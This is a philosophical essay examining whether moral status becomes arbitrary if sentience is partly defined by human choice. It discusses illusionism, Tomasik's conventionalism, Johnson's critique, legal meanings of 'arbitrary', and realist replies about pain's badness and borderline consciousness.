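# The arbitrariness objection to treating moral status as partly chosen

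## How moral status could be partly a matter of choice

The arbitrariness objection is that any boundary of moral concern that depends partly on human choice is arbitrary. On the usual view, a creature matters for its own sake if it can feel, and whether it can feel is a fact about the creature, however hard to discover. Some philosophers deny that there is any such fact beyond the facts about what the creature's body and brain do. If they are right, people have to decide which of those activities count as feeling, and so they partly choose which creatures matter morally.

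### Moral status and sentience

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has *moral status* if it matters morally for its own sake, at least to some degree. A dog has moral status if there is a reason to spare it pain for its own sake, regardless of how that affects anyone else. Things without moral status can still matter. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) gives the example of a wheelchair, which may matter a great deal because of what it does for its owner, but not in its own right. Similarly, Kant, on one reading, opposed cruelty to animals because people who practise it may go on to mistreat humans, which is a reason not to hurt a dog even if the dog has no moral status.

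*Sentience* is the capacity to feel, especially to feel pleasure and pain. The philosopher David Chalmers points out in *Sentience and Moral Status* that some writers use the word to mean consciousness in general, others to mean pleasure and suffering in particular, and a few to mean only responsiveness to stimuli.

Sentience matters to moral status because it gives a being interests. Breaking a dog's leg is bad for the dog because the dog feels it, while smashing a cup is not bad for the cup. Jeremy Bentham made the capacity to suffer his test of moral status in 1789, and Peter Singer argued in *Animal Liberation* (1975) that a being that can neither suffer nor enjoy anything has no interests to consider. Chalmers tests the link between consciousness and moral status with a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill either one conscious human or five "zombies", beings as much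 like humans as possible except that they feel nothing. A common intuition, though not a universal one, is to save the human, which suggests that much of a being's moral status depends on consciousness.

Philosophers disagree about whether pleasure and pain are the only things that count. Chalmers imagines conscious beings who perceive, think and pursue projects but never feel anything pleasant or unpleasant, and he thinks it would be monstrous to kill one of them to save an hour's drive. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Andreas Mogensen argues that autonomy can confer moral standing on a being that has no welfare at all. Both arguments concern what else might confer status, while the dispute over arbitrariness depends only on the weaker and more widely shared claim that a being that can suffer matters for that reason.

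### What illusionists deny

Keith Frankish (2024), in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, distinguishes two senses of the word "pain". In the functional sense, pain is a large set of bodily, mental and behavioural reactions to harm. For example, someone who touches a hot pan pulls away, can think of nothing else for a while, nurses the hand and is warier of pans afterwards. In the phenomenal sense, pain is the awfulness itself, a quality the sufferer knows directly and which is distinct from these reactions.

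*Phenomenal facts* are facts about what it is like to be a system, understood as something beyond its physical make-up and workings. The phrase "what it is like" comes from Thomas Nagel, who argued that no description of an organism's physical operation could reveal the character of its experience, and that humans can never know the inner life of a bat. *Phenomenal realism* is the view that phenomenal facts exist. For a phenomenal realist, whether a bee feels is a fact that nobody gets to decide, like its weight.

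*Illusionism* is the view that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist, and that we need to explain why it seems to. On the version Frankish prefers, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own reactions, much as a computer's graphical interface gives a simple picture of complicated data, and people mistake the model for a private inner quality. Illusionists accept that people are in pain. Frankish compares them with Hippocrates, who accepted that people had seizures but denied that epilepsy was a divine affliction. For illusionists, pain is a functional state, and being sentient means functioning in the right way.

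Other reductive materialists reach the same conclusion in different terms. Some keep the word "consciousness" and define it by what brains do, while others prefer to drop it. Brian Tomasik, an essayist on the ethics of suffering, treats these as the same view in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He compares consciousness with life. Once a biologist has described how a thing metabolises, grows and reproduces, the only question left is how to use the word "alive" in borderline cases. He distinguishes this view from a more popular kind of physicalism, whose adherents believe that pain is a brain process but that researchers can establish this only by matching feelings with brain states. These physicalists still think the answer about the bee doesn't depend on anyone's definitions, so they agree with the realists on the matter of choice.

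Critics of illusionism, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) recounts, object that having the illusion of pain already involves feeling something. Illusionists answer that an illusion requires only a false representation in the brain, which need not feel like anything. This debate is older and broader than the argument about arbitrariness, which assumes that illusionism is true and concerns what follows for ethics.

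### Tables and picnic rocks

Tomasik draws the consequence in his main essay on consciousness, also on Reducing Suffering, by comparing two objects. The first has four legs and people eat on it, and everyone calls it a table. The second is a rock on a beach. Most people would say the rock is not a table, until they imagine sitting beside it for a picnic with the food laid out on top. They know the rock's shape, its weight and what is on it, so the only open question is whether to stretch the word "table" to cover it. Tomasik thinks the question of whether a digital mind is really conscious is of the same kind.

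The comparison relies on a picture of how concepts work, in which each object is a point in a space with one dimension for every feature a thing can have. Tables form a cluster in this space because flat tops, legs and dinner plates tend to occur together, and the word "table" names that cluster. The picnic rock lies some distance from its center. In Tomasik's view, "conscious" names another cluster, whose members tend to broadcast information widely within the brain, keep track of their own states, learn from damage and (in the human case) report on what is happening to them. If a system has some of these features but lacks others, the concept neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

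Adriano Mannino objected to Tomasik that nobody learns what pain is from a list of features. Mannino knows what pain is because he sometimes has it, and by "pain" he means *this*. Tomasik replies that defining by pointing works for electrons because they are all physically identical, so pointing to one picks out the rest, but no two minds are identical. If "this" means exactly what is going on in Mannino's head, nobody else has ever been in pain. If it means anything similar enough, someone has to choose which similarities count and how close is close enough. This reply will not persuade a phenomenal realist, who thinks that Mannino shares one inner quality with every other sufferer and that his pointing picks it out. But for anyone who already rejects phenomenal facts, it is hard to see what else his pointing could pick out that all sufferers share.

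Whether the rock is a table matters little. Tomasik says that without ethics the dispute over "pain" would be equally trivial, a matter of people using a word in different ways. He wants to know which minds deserve moral consideration, so he defines a "conscious emotion" as a physical operation that he cares about morally. Under this definition, deciding what the term covers also decides what to care about. A reader could separate the two decisions by taking the meaning of "conscious" from neuroscience or the dictionary and then asking whether consciousness so defined matters. Tomasik allows that his argument would still hold after this change, and the moral decision would still have to be made at some point.

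People who accept the cluster picture can still disagree about how widely a concept applies. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016) records a discussion with Luke Muehlhauser, who was investigating for the grantmaker which kinds of being merit moral concern. Neither man expected a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious systems. Tomasik argued that every point in the space is some finite distance from the centre of the "consciousness" cluster, so everything fits the concept a little, including electrons, to which he gives a tiny moral weight. Muehlhauser found this a strange way to use concepts. He said that a person who likes contemporary brutalist architecture in Ukraine has no reason to like sea slugs slightly. Someone can therefore think that people partly decide where sentience stops and still think that it stops somewhere.

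### What people decide and what they find out

*Conventionalism about sentience* is the view that we partly decide the criterion for counting as sentient, while whether a system meets the criterion is a matter of fact. Tomasik's comparison with justice shows why this doesn't mean that insects suffer if people say so. People argue about what justice is, and examining a society won't settle the argument. But once they have agreed on a definition, how just a society is depends on facts about that society. Someone who defines justice as equality before the law can be badly wrong about whether a particular country's courts deliver it.

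Joseph Gough (2024), in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, describes this division of labour with two terms from the philosopher Brian Epstein. *Anchors* are facts that fix the limits of a category, and *grounds* are facts about an individual that put it inside or outside the category. Gough's example is a teapot. The grounds that make a particular pot a teapot might be its shape, size and resistance to heat. The anchors explain why those are the requirements for teapots, and they include how people make tea, what they intend and what their health requires. If people began brewing tea differently, the category might change even though the pot would not. But given what people use teapots for, nobody can make a colander a teapot just by wishing it were one.

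In these terms, the conventionalist holds that human decisions are among the anchors of "sentient", and that the grounds are facts about the animal or the program. Gough does not hold this view, but the distinction is useful even without his own conclusion, which is that moral facts help to determine which systems are conscious. He argues for that conclusion from the scientific debate about pain in fish, and leaves open whether moral facts serve as anchors or as grounds.

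The word "decide" can be misleading here. The requirements for teapots grew out of what people did, not out of a deliberate choice, and a criterion for suffering has a history too. Tomasik suggests starting from the brain processes that accompany suffering in humans and other complex animals, and trying to work out what is bad about them. The human cases are therefore included from the start, and the decision is about how to generalise from them.

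### Do insects suffer?

Tomasik reframes the question of whether insects suffer. He asks whether the operations in an insect's brain are similar enough to the ones people call "suffering" in themselves that people decide to care about them. To answer this, people have to decide what similarity to require and investigate whether insects have it.

Suppose first that someone thinks an animal need only detect damage and recoil to count as suffering. Biologists call this capacity *nociception*, and insects have it. *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, a study of the black garden ant, describes how sensory neurons near the surface of an insect's body fire in response to potentially damaging stimuli, and how the signal travels through the nerve cord to centres in the brain. By this criterion, insects suffer. Pain researchers, however, reserve the word "pain" for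 an emotional response that goes beyond the reflex.

A stricter criterion might require that harm change what the animal does later, and that avoiding harm compete with its other aims. It is harder to establish whether an animal meets this criterion, and the evidence is newer. *Ascending nociceptive pathways drive rapid escape and sustained avoidance in adult Drosophila*, on fruit flies, cites evidence that insects learn to avoid harmful stimuli, reorder their priorities after encountering one, and generalise from one kind of threat to another. *Honeybee Sentience* adds that bees groom their wounds at length and trade off one motive against another. At least some insects therefore meet this criterion.

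Tomasik's own example of a criterion is even more demanding. It requires self-awareness directed at "painful" signals, so that the animal has some higher-level grasp of what is happening to it as well as receiving the signal. He calls it an open factual question whether insects model themselves in this way. Someone who adopted this criterion and then claimed, without checking the evidence, that flies do not suffer would be guessing and might be wrong.

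A realist and a conventionalist interpret the same laboratory findings differently. *Honeybee Sentience* describes the bees' abilities, then treats whether bees truly feel pain or only react to harm as a further question that those abilities don't settle. This is the realist view, in which trade-offs and wound-grooming are evidence of something else. Tomasik calls this view wrongheaded in *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness*, a 2014 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He says such findings are part of what people mean by "pain", and that a full description of them leaves nothing hidden to guess at. He still accepts outward behaviour as evidence of inner processing, because much of what matters morally about suffering happens deep inside the brain, where it is difficult to inspect. But this uncertainty is about how the brain works, and enough neuroscience would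 remove it.

Governments have to decide how much evidence of sentience to act on, a practical decision that is easily confused with conventionalism but doesn't depend on it. In 2022 the United Kingdom legally recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient. In *Breaking News*, Walter Veit (2026) explains that he joined 125 other academics and professionals in an open letter to British ministers in November because evidence of sentience in some insects is mounting, and no established process determines when it should prompt a review of their legal position. A phenomenal realist could consistently sign that letter, since a government has to make this decision even if feeling is a plain fact. A conventionalist also has to make an earlier decision about what the evidence is supposed to be evidence of.

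Suppose two entomologists agree about every neuron in an ant and everything the ant does, but disagree about whether it suffers. A phenomenal realist thinks one of them is mistaken about the ant, even if nobody will ever find out which. On Tomasik's view, neither has to be mistaken about the ant. They draw the limits of "suffering" in different places, and they disagree about which processes to care about.

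## The charge that a chosen line is arbitrary

### The mouse's experience

The arbitrariness objection starts from a conviction that whether an animal feels anything can't depend on how people use a word. Chalmers expresses this conviction in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). He asks whether a mouse has beliefs, whether bacteria learn and whether a computer virus is alive, and thinks the best answer each time is "in a sense yes, in a sense no". Belief, learning and life are functional concepts, which describe what a thing does, and their boundaries are vague enough that the answer depends on where people draw them. But when he asks whether the mouse has conscious experience, he says that either there is something it is like to be the mouse or there isn't, and that nobody can define its experience, however faint, "into or out of existence".

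Chalmers offers this as an argument about concepts. If every functional concept in the area has vague boundaries and the concept of consciousness doesn't, then consciousness isn't a functional concept. In the passage, he draws no conclusion about how anyone should treat mice.

An example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, quoted in Lee's *Alien Subjectivity and the Importance of Consciousness* (2012), makes the moral stakes plainer. Parfit imagines an insect or an extraterrestrial that wriggles violently after an injury. Scientists know everything about its behaviour and nervous system, and they ask whether it is in great pain or is a machine that feels nothing. Parfit finds it incredible that these could be two descriptions of the same state of affairs, which would make the question merely verbal. Lee suspects that many materialists would agree with Parfit, but he argues that they shouldn't,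 because no complicated physical property could mark so deep a difference between creatures.

Chin (2015), in *Borderline consciousness, phenomenal consciousness, and artificial consciousness*, finds in the mouse passage a hidden assumption that people may stipulate whether a creature is conscious only if there is no definite fact about it already. Chin replies that the word "conscious" may be indefinite even if nothing about the mouse is. Suppose neuroscientists find two overlapping patterns of activity in conscious humans, one brief and local, the other longer-lasting and spread across the brain. People who used the word in the past had no reason to choose between the two. Scientists could now choose which pattern the word refers to, and a mouse might have the local pattern but not the widespread one. Their choice would change how they classify the mouse without changing which patterns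 it has.

A phenomenal realist will say that this changes the subject. Chin reports that the philosopher Timothy Williamson compares stipulating an exact boundary for the word "thin" to stipulating birth dates for Roman emperors. A historian who assigns an emperor a birthday has not learned when he was born. Chin thinks the comparison is unfair to a choice between two real patterns in the brain, but that depends on whether phenomenal facts exist. If they do, the mouse's experience is like the emperor's unknown birthday, and classifying the mouse leaves the original question unanswered. If they don't, the scientists have left nothing out. Chalmers's remark therefore can't refute someone who has already rejected phenomenal facts, but it does show that such a person gives up the assurance that an animal's agony is a fact independent of anyone's decision about what to call agony.

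### Gnireffus

Michael Edward Johnson, of the Qualia Research Institute, based an argument about ethics on this loss. His *Against Functionalism* (2017) criticises the Foundational Research Institute, a Berlin group that studied how to reduce suffering and later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. Johnson mostly criticises passages from essays by Tomasik, one of the group's founders.

Johnson invents a word, "gnireffus", which is "suffering" spelled backwards. He imagines announcing that gnireffus is the most terrible thing in the cosmos and that everyone has a moral duty to minimise it. He adds that what counts as gnireffus is rather subjective, that no definition is better than the others, and that nobody can tell objectively whether a physical system contains any. His listeners would object, and Johnson thinks they should object in the same way to anyone who campaigns against suffering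 while holding Tomasik's view of it. He suspects that such a campaign relies on people's sense that suffering is perfectly real, which Tomasik's view doesn't justify. More generally, he says people can care about a thing only to the degree that they can define it objectively.

The principle is too strong as it stands. Someone can care a great deal about a friendship without being able to say what separates a friend from an acquaintance. Johnson admits that the comparison with gnireffus is inexact. The difference matters because Tomasik's account starts from examples of suffering, which everybody can give, while nobody can give an example of gnireffus.

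A more modest complaint remains after these corrections. Someone who asks others to make sacrifices for the sake of insects, or to stop running a certain computer program, should explain to them what the sacrifice is for. If the explanation ends with "because this is what I have decided to call suffering", the others have no reason to do what is asked.

Johnson also sees a danger in combining three ideas he finds in the institute's work: that suffering is what is bad, that eliminating it is critically important, and that each person must define it for themselves. Any two of these seem harmless to him, but someone who held all three could justify almost anything, because they could define the overriding goal however they chose. He directs this warning at the ideas, and says the institute's researchers were thoughtful and cooperative in practice. He also doubts that people who define suffering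 differently could ever settle their disagreement.

Johnson reports a reply from Max Daniel, then the institute's executive director. Daniel said that, on Tomasik's view, the concept of suffering is loose in the same way as the concept of a table. He asked why this should be a problem for suffering, when nobody thinks it makes it incoherent to talk about tables or to want one.

Johnson replies with an idea from Wittgenstein. If "suffering" gets its meaning from its place in a network of ordinary language, it will lose that meaning as people use it further outside that network. The institute wanted to use it far outside, for artificial intelligences, simulated brains and even video game characters. Johnson says one can treat suffering as a point in the network of language or speak coherently about it in these new settings, but doing both seems problematic.

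This answer concedes part of Daniel's point, because the problem is now distance from the familiar cases rather than looseness alone. Johnson is right that distance makes a difference. Most of what surrounds human suffering, such as a body to protect and a voice to cry out with, is missing from a video game character or is there only as a picture. Still, people often use words in new settings without talking nonsense, as when they kept saying that ships "sailed" after ships lost their sails. But nobody is better or worse off because of what people call a steamship's movement or a picnic rock. Daniel's comparison shows only that a loose word can be meaningful, while the objection at its strongest is about whether such a word can decide which beings matter.

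### The argument in five steps

Combining Chalmers's contrast with Johnson's worry gives an argument with five steps.

1. If there are no phenomenal facts, the only differences between one system and another are physical and functional.
2. Those differences do not themselves say where the line between sentient and non-sentient systems goes.
3. So people fix the line by choosing it.
4. A choice that the facts do not fix rests on preference.
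5. Moral status must not rest on preference.

The conclusion is that, without phenomenal facts, no line between sentient and non-sentient systems can settle which of them have moral status.

The first step only spells out what it means to deny phenomenal facts. The second is harder to establish, and Lee's paper contains the best support for it. The philosopher Galen Strawson called the division between beings that experience and everything else arguably the most important theoretical line in the whole of reality. If a line that deep existed, nobody would have to choose where to put it. Lee argues that if materialism is true, there is probably no such line. Human consciousness is one of a family of properties that resemble each other in different ways and to different degrees, and several of them are about equally significant. An alien could have a state that did for it roughly what consciousness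 does for people, and nothing in nature would make the human version the special one. Lee applies this argument only to how deep a division consciousness marks in nature, and leaves its moral importance for other work. But he observes that people usually take the moral importance to depend on the natural division. They think that because a zombie's "pain" is nothing like real pain, it isn't bad.

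Johnson would go further and say that even the functional differences are a matter of choice. He says that if you shake a bag of popcorn, then under some interpretation the moving kernels have carried out the computation that simulates a person being tortured. Tomasik has written that there is no objective meaning to "the computation" a physical system performs, so Johnson concludes that Tomasik can't say whether the popcorn suffered. Tomasik's reply, which Johnson reports and partly accepts, is that some interpretations are more natural and useful than others. The popcorn example is weaker than it looks, because an interpreter would have to assign a meaning to every position of every kernel after watching them move, and the assignment wouldn't help predict the next shake. Describing a mouse's brain as registering damage and avoiding its source does let us predict what the mouse will do.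 The second step is safer if it rests on Lee's point, since Lee accepts that there are facts about what each system does and asks which of them matter.

The third step follows if "choosing" includes the slow growth of habits and usage as well as deliberate decisions. Only the last two steps involve ethics. The fifth is very appealing because of cases like this one. Suppose the owner of a shrimp farm learns everything about the nervous systems of shrimp, then adopts a criterion of suffering just strict enough to exclude them. If the owner is free to choose the criterion, it is hard to say what the owner has done wrong. Yet most people believe that whether the shrimp have a claim on the owner doesn't depend on what the owner wants.

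Even if all five steps are sound, the argument shows only that doing without phenomenal facts would create problems for ethics. Those problems are not evidence about what goes on in a brain, so they don't show that phenomenal facts exist. Someone who accepts every step could become a phenomenal realist or conclude that moral status must depend on something other than sentience.

### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

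None of the five steps contains the word "arbitrary", but people who state the objection briefly nearly always use it. The word has several meanings, and lawyers have had to deal with that ambiguity because courts strike down decisions for being arbitrary. Wright, in *Arbitrariness*, a study of the idea in American administrative law, concludes that no standard definition is possible. Four meanings matter here.

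A line can be *arbitrary in its exact place*, meaning that there is no reason to put it there rather than slightly to one side. A speed limit of 30 miles an hour is arbitrary in this way, since nobody can say why it should be 30 and not 31. The classic description comes from Justice Holmes's dissent in *Louisville Gas Co. v. Coleman* (1928), a U.S. Supreme Court tax case. Kentucky taxed the recording of a mortgage if the loan ran for five years or more, and exempted shorter loans. Holmes would have upheld the tax. He observed that the law has to separate night from day and childhood from maturity, and that any point it picks "seems arbitrary" to someone who ignores the need to pick one. He thought judges should accept the legislature's point unless it is "very wide of any reasonable mark". Justice Brandeis, who also dissented, listed similar lines that the court had allowed, including a fire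 inspection law that covered hotels with 50 rooms but not hotels with 49.

A concern can be *arbitrary in its starting point*, when the person who has it could easily have started elsewhere. Someone who supports her hometown football team would support a different one if she had grown up in another town. A friend of Tomasik's made this complaint in an exchange that Tomasik published on Reducing Suffering, saying it seemed completely arbitrary to care about some movements of particles and not others. Tomasik remarks in the same essay that anyone who puts a definite boundary around a concept must accept some arbitrariness at the border. The friend's complaint would apply even if every concept had a sharp border, because it is about why anyone cares about what lies inside.

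A practice can be *arbitrary in treating like cases differently*. For instance, a teacher might take marks off one late essay but not another handed in at the same hour. The majority in the Kentucky case condemned the tax on this ground. Two loans could be identical except that one ran for 60 months and the other for 59, and only the borrower with the longer loan would pay. The majority accepted that a longer loan might justify a larger tax, but not that one extra month could determine whether a borrower paid any tax.

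Finally, a decision can be *arbitrary as mere preference*, when nothing supports it except that someone wants it. In *Arbitrariness*, a lecture on the rule of law, Endicott (2014) defines arbitrariness as a lack of reason, and arbitrary government as rule "by the mere will of the rulers". His example is a parent who tells a child what it may eat and, when the child asks why, says "because I said so". Endicott thinks parents may be entitled to some power of this kind, but in a government the same power would be tyranny.

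### Where the argument can slip

The first three steps show that the location of any exact boundary around "suffering" is arbitrary. They also make it plausible that its starting point is arbitrary, because creatures with other bodies and sympathies might have begun from other examples. They don't show that the boundary treats similar cases differently, which depends on which criterion people choose and whether they apply it to everyone. But a criterion that gave one insect full protection and a nearly identical insect none would be open to the same complaint as the 59-month loan.

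The fifth step is about mere preference. It is convincing because a being's moral claims shouldn't depend on somebody's say-so. The fourth step therefore has to show that a line whose exact place is arbitrary is also a matter of mere preference. This step is easy to miss in the usual short form of the objection, which uses "arbitrary" in both senses: the line is arbitrary, nothing arbitrary may decide who matters, and therefore the line may not decide who matters. The first premise is true if "arbitrary" means that the line could have been drawn slightly to one side, and the second is plausible if it means that the line rests on a whim. No single meaning makes both premises clearly true, so the argument fails in this form.

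The speed limit is open to one of the two complaints but not the other. Nobody can defend 30 over 31, but there are good reasons to have a limit and, on a street with a school, to set it nearer 30 than 90. Endicott makes a similar point about judges. A British law of 1977 requires certain terms in consumer contracts to be "reasonable" and leaves judges to work out which ones are. This gives them a great deal of freedom, but he denies that the power is arbitrary, because Parliament had good reason to give it to them.

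A choice can be rational even when there is no reason to prefer one option to another. In *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law*, Vermeule considers government agencies that are too uncertain to attach probabilities to the outcomes. Such an agency may have no reason to favour one option on its merits but still have a good reason to choose. Vermeule argues that even a coin toss can then be a rational way to decide.

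To repair the argument, an objector needs to add the premise that when the facts about brains and behaviour don't settle where the line goes, preference is the only reason to put it in one place rather than another. The objector can defend this premise for moral status in two ways while admitting that it is false for speed limits.

One reply to the comparison with speed limits is that the reasons for a speed limit come from a purpose people had before they chose the number. They already care about pedestrians, so they can count the deaths at 30 and at 40. A line around sentience seems to have no such earlier purpose, because it determines whose deaths to count. Anyone who proposes to place it where it would prevent the most suffering must already know which beings suffer. The objector can then say that only preference is left to decide where the line goes.

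A critic can also point out how much the facts leave open. Holmes was defending lines that might have gone a little to one side. The criteria for insect suffering differ far more, since the loosest includes practically every insect and the strictest perhaps none. A legislature with that much latitude could set the speed limit at 5 or at 500. In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, Dung discusses a related argument, that sentience couldn't have its moral importance if it were indeterminate which beings are sentient.

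The first defence is strong against someone who has to draw the whole line from nothing. Conventionalists don't claim to do that, since they count humans in pain and dogs with broken legs as having moral status from the start. The objector therefore has to show that what people can learn from these cases, such as what is bad about a broken leg, gives them no reason to draw the rest of the line one way rather than another. The second defence doesn't depend on starting from nothing, because people who agree completely about the dog can still disagree about every insect.

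## Accepting the charge and turning it on the realist

Tomasik accepts his friend's complaint that it is arbitrary to care about some movements of particles and not others. His answer, on Reducing Suffering, begins "Arbitrary, yes". He then argues that even if there were phenomenal facts, caring about them would be just as arbitrary. If he is right, the objection counts against everyone who thinks suffering matters, and a phenomenal realist can't use it against conventionalists in particular.

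### The pain particle

Tomasik describes himself as a machine that responds to thoughts of suffering with a desire to reduce it. Every machine responds to some movements of particles and not to others, and he asks what else caring could look like. He imagines a "pain particle", a basic ingredient of the world that corresponds to the feeling of suffering. If it existed, whether a creature suffered would not depend on anyone's definitions. But Tomasik sees no reason why caring about this particle would be less arbitrary than caring about certain processes in brains.

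Someone might answer that pain is special because it isn't physical. Tomasik replies that we would still need a reason to care about non-physical things. He asks whether, if the only non-physical thing in the universe were the feeling of putting your foot into silly putty, that feeling would be all you cared about. The example works well because this feeling is itself an experience. A state could be phenomenal in whatever sense a realist wants and still matter very little, so being phenomenal can't be all that makes agony matter.

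The friend also asked why Tomasik still cares once he has realised that there is nothing special about these patterns. Tomasik answered that ice cream is only a particular arrangement of atoms, but knowing this doesn't make it taste worse or make anyone want it less. Pain doesn't hurt less once you know that it involves chemical and electrical signals in nerves. This is true, but ice cream is an awkward example because taste in food is the standard case of mere preference, and someone who dislikes ice cream has made no mistake. The 
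comparison would suggest that the shrimp farm owner, who defined suffering so as to leave shrimp out, makes no mistake in being indifferent to them.

The friend's last question is harder. People have countless concerns that they never chose, and if all of them are equally arbitrary, why would concern about pain survive careful reflection while the others fell away? The friend took its survival as a sign that pain really is special. Tomasik replied that this is how he is built. He puts preventing suffering far above eating ice cream, and he cares about sorting pebbles into heaps only as a means to something else. This explains why he cares, but the friend wanted to know whether he has a reason to. Tomasik addresses that elsewhere in the exchange, where he says that "all ethics is ultimately arbitrary".

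He concedes in these answers that his starting point could have been different, since a machine built differently would care about something else. He also concedes that moral concern ultimately rests only on preference, but this doesn't follow from the first concession. A historian who took up Rome because of a childhood holiday might easily have taken up China instead, but she can still have good reasons for what she writes about Rome.

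### Asking why any fact should matter

The argument applies to any fact about a creature, phenomenal or not, because a person can accept the fact and still ask why it should matter. If being able to ask this makes caring about brain processes arbitrary, it makes caring about phenomenal facts arbitrary too. G. E. Moore argued similarly in 1903 that whatever natural property someone offers as the definition of "good", it still makes sense to ask whether things with that property are good.

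Tomasik (2014) reasons in the same way about the mystery of consciousness in *My Confusions about the Hard Problem of Consciousness*, which includes a dialogue between an intuitive and a reductionist side of his mind. The reductionist side says that a soul wouldn't explain experience, because we could then ask why the soul feels the way it does. He compares this with using God to explain the origin of the universe, which only moves the puzzle back a step.

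However, being able to ask a question doesn't show that it has no answer. People could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O until chemists found out that it was. Someone who had never been in pain could sensibly ask what was so bad about it, and a phenomenal realist will say that the answer is obvious to everybody else. Realists also expect phenomenal facts to settle which creatures can feel pain. The parity argument could succeed against one of these views and fail against the other.

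### Whether pain shows that it is bad

Someone who has burnt her hand minds the pain without having to look for a reason. Kammerer sets out this thought carefully in *Ethics without sentience*, although he is a materialist and ends up arguing against it. We seem able to tell that pain is bad just by attending to it, without any moral theory. It also seems bad in itself, apart from any bad memories it leaves. Other moral opinions seem less secure. Most ancient Greeks apparently saw nothing intrinsically bad in slavery, and Kant thought masturbation was very bad, but it is hard to see how anyone could be mistaken in the same way about whether pain is bad.

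If this is right, at least people who have felt pain have an answer to why anyone should care about it. But the answer covers less than a realist might want. It works for agony but not for the feeling of silly putty, so the reason to care comes from the awfulness of some experiences and not from experience in general. It also applies first to the person in pain. The burn may make it evident to her that her pain is bad for her, but attending to her own hand can't show her that a stranger's pain gives her a reason to help. Kammerer distinguishes what is bad for the one who feels it from what is simply bad. A realist can get from the first to the second by saying that the same feeling must be bad whoever has it. That is plausible, but it is a demand for consistency that a conventionalist can make too. The realist's advantage is that she thinks there is a definite fact about whether two creatures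 have the same feeling.

Kammerer challenges materialists' use of this evidence with what he calls the argument from justification. People are confident that felt pain has a special kind of badness because introspection, the way we observe our own mental states, seems to show it. But introspection also seems to show that pain is simple, non-physical and directly known to the sufferer. If materialism is true, pain is none of these things. Either phenomenal pain doesn't exist, as illusionists hold, or it is a complicated physical process that introspection misrepresents. Kammerer concludes that if introspection is wrong about so much, we should also distrust what it seems to show about value. He doesn't claim that pain is harmless, and his argument weakens the case for its special badness without disproving it.

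Kammerer adds that finding a sharp boundary would not help. Suppose neuroscientists discovered a single natural property that perfectly matched people's introspective judgements, and that every creature either definitely had or definitely lacked. We would no longer have to decide where sentience stops, but he says we would still have to wonder why that property should be particularly valuable, since it would be nothing like what people thought they were observing in themselves. Tomasik raised the same question about the pain particle against realists, but here it is a problem for materialists.

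Dung replies that introspection is reliable about some things and not others. Materialists agree that people know when they are in pain or looking at a tomato. They think introspection misleads people when it makes experience seem non-physical or irreducible. The judgement that pain is bad does not imply that pain is either. Borrowing an idea from Muehlhauser, Dung says that a person whose foot hurts judges, roughly, that whatever this is, it is really bad. That judgement could be true whether "this" is a brain process or something else.

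Kammerer gives three answers in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024). First, extreme confidence is easier to damage than moderate confidence. A reader who thinks the Bible contains some historical truth can easily accept that it contains a mistake, while one who thinks it infallible can't. Second, he suggests that the badness of pain seemed beyond doubt because people thought they knew their pain directly, and materialists have to deny that they do. Third, he says that Dung defends too weak a claim, namely that consciousness sometimes contributes to value. Kammerer is attacking the stronger belief that felt pain matters far more than the most similar unfelt processes, such as those that may continue in an anaesthetised patient during surgery. A judgement that sets felt pain apart in this way resembles the other introspective judgements that materialists reject. Kammerer expects opponents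 to dispute that comparison, and he admits that he can't say exactly how much justification the belief has lost.

Kammerer's point about immediate knowledge seems the most damaging. A materialist can no longer say that nobody could be wrong about the badness of pain. But Kammerer goes too far when he suggests in the earlier article that this belief is now no better than other moral impressions, and offers the Greeks' acceptance of slavery as a comparison. The people who knew most about being enslaved had the most reason to reject slavery, whereas those who know most about agony are usually the surest that it is bad.

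The argument from justification has little force against a phenomenal realist, as Kammerer says. Someone who thinks consciousness can't be reduced to anything physical may also hold that it is exactly as it seems, and even that introspection can't be wrong about it. She can then answer Tomasik's question about why pain matters with a confidence that materialists have lost. Her answer depends on there being phenomenal facts, which Kammerer's argument gives nobody a reason to believe, and on introspection being accurate. A realist who thinks introspection sometimes misleads us gets only part of the benefit. But if she is right on both counts, she is better placed than the materialist to justify claims about value.

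### Whether experience has a sharp edge

Phenomenal facts could explain why pain matters and still leave it unclear where sentience stops. Chalmers expected them to settle every case, saying that either there is something it is like to be a mouse or there isn't. Michael Antony and Jonathan Simon have each argued for this view. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, explains and rejects both arguments.

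Antony argues that the concept of consciousness isn't vague, because we can't conceive of a gradual series of cases from conscious to not conscious. People who understand "bald", which is vague, can picture a row of men with less and less hair, from a full head to none, with doubtful cases in the middle. Antony can't find anything that would vary along a similar row for consciousness. A point of view won't work, because anything that has one is already conscious. Brain activity won't work either, because the concept of consciousness is neutral between materialism and its rivals, so understanding the word doesn't tell you that consciousness varies with what a brain does.

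Simon asks for a description of a borderline case that would show any competent speaker why it is borderline. He thinks no purely physical description could do this, because we can imagine a being that fits the description and feels nothing. Everyday examples don't do it either. A person falling asleep or listening to a tone fade may seem half conscious of something, but there could still be an exact moment when the experience stops.

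Schwitzgebel thinks such arguments demand something impossible. People who try to conceive of a borderline conscious snail usually try to imagine what it would be like to be that snail. But if the snail is a borderline case, there is nothing definite that it is like, so whatever experience they imagine will be the wrong one. He compares them to someone who looks through a filter that shows only clearly bald people and concludes that nobody is in between. Their failure to conceive of a borderline case may show only that they have an incomplete grasp of consciousness. He suggests that people in 1500 might have thought that lead shaded gradually into gold and that living things were sharply distinct from everything else, when the truth is closer to the reverse.

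Another difference from baldness is that one bald man can be closer to the borderline than another, while all clearly conscious states may seem equally conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that cars, bicycles and buses are all equally vehicles, but it is unclear whether a motor home without its wheels is one.

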